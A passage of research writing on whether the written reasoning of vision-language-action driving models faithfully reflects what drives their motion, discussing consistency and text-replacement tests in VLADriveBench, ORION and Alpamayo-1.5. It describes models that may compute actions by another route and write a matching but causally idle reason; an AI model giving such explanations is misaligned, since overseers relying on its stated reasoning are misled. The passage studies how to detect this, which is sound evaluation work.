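Manalu and colleagues acknowledge recent work warning that passing one such test does not establish that an explanation is faithful, and that omitting an influential factor does not make it unfaithful. Any short explanation leaves things out. A driver who braked earlier because the road was wet might say only "I stopped for the red light." In the hazard scenes, Foutter and colleagues' planner changed its path in 31.8% of cases, but its explanations mentioned the hazard in only 18.2%. Where the planner reacted to a hazard without mentioning it, the explanation may have been incomplete without being false.

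This is a good objection to treating every omission as a fault, but it does not excuse an explanation that names a cause that made no difference. If the car stops for a pedestrian and its text mentions only a red light, the researcher can test the explanation by removing the red light, the pedestrian, or both. If the light had no effect, alone or together with anything else, the text is wrong, and would still be wrong if it also mentioned the pedestrian.

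Foutter and colleagues accept that their consistency check can show that a system is not mechanistically faithful, but not that it is. They call a system mechanistically faithful if the written reasoning is the only route from the image to the action, so that overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn. The reasoning and action in such a system would always be consistent, so any inconsistency shows that a system is not faithful. Consistency proves little, because the system may have computed the motion by another route and written a matching reason. Any VLA whose planner can also use the images directly fails this demanding standard.

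*VLADriveBench* uses several tests together. ORION passes a test that compares its words with its motion, but fails one that scrambles the words. Alpamayo-1.5 does badly in the comparison, yet its motion changes in the expected direction when its text is replaced. Either test alone would have been misleading about one of the models.

A failed replacement test can also be interpreted in more than one way. If the text and the images both show a pedestrian, deleting the text may change nothing because the images are enough, just as removing the red light changed nothing at the rainy junction. Defenders of the stated reason can therefore argue that the text was a cause and the images were a backup. A researcher could check this by removing the images and the record of recent motion, leaving only the text. But no car drives on text alone, and a reason that affects the car only when those other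 inputs are missing does not explain an ordinary stop.

An engineer can work through all eight combinations of a rule engine's three predicates and know exactly what each warning contributed. A VLA has no such list of combinations, and its text gives one or two causes out of everything in the image. A researcher can test those causes by removing them from the image, but cannot test a cause that nobody has thought of.
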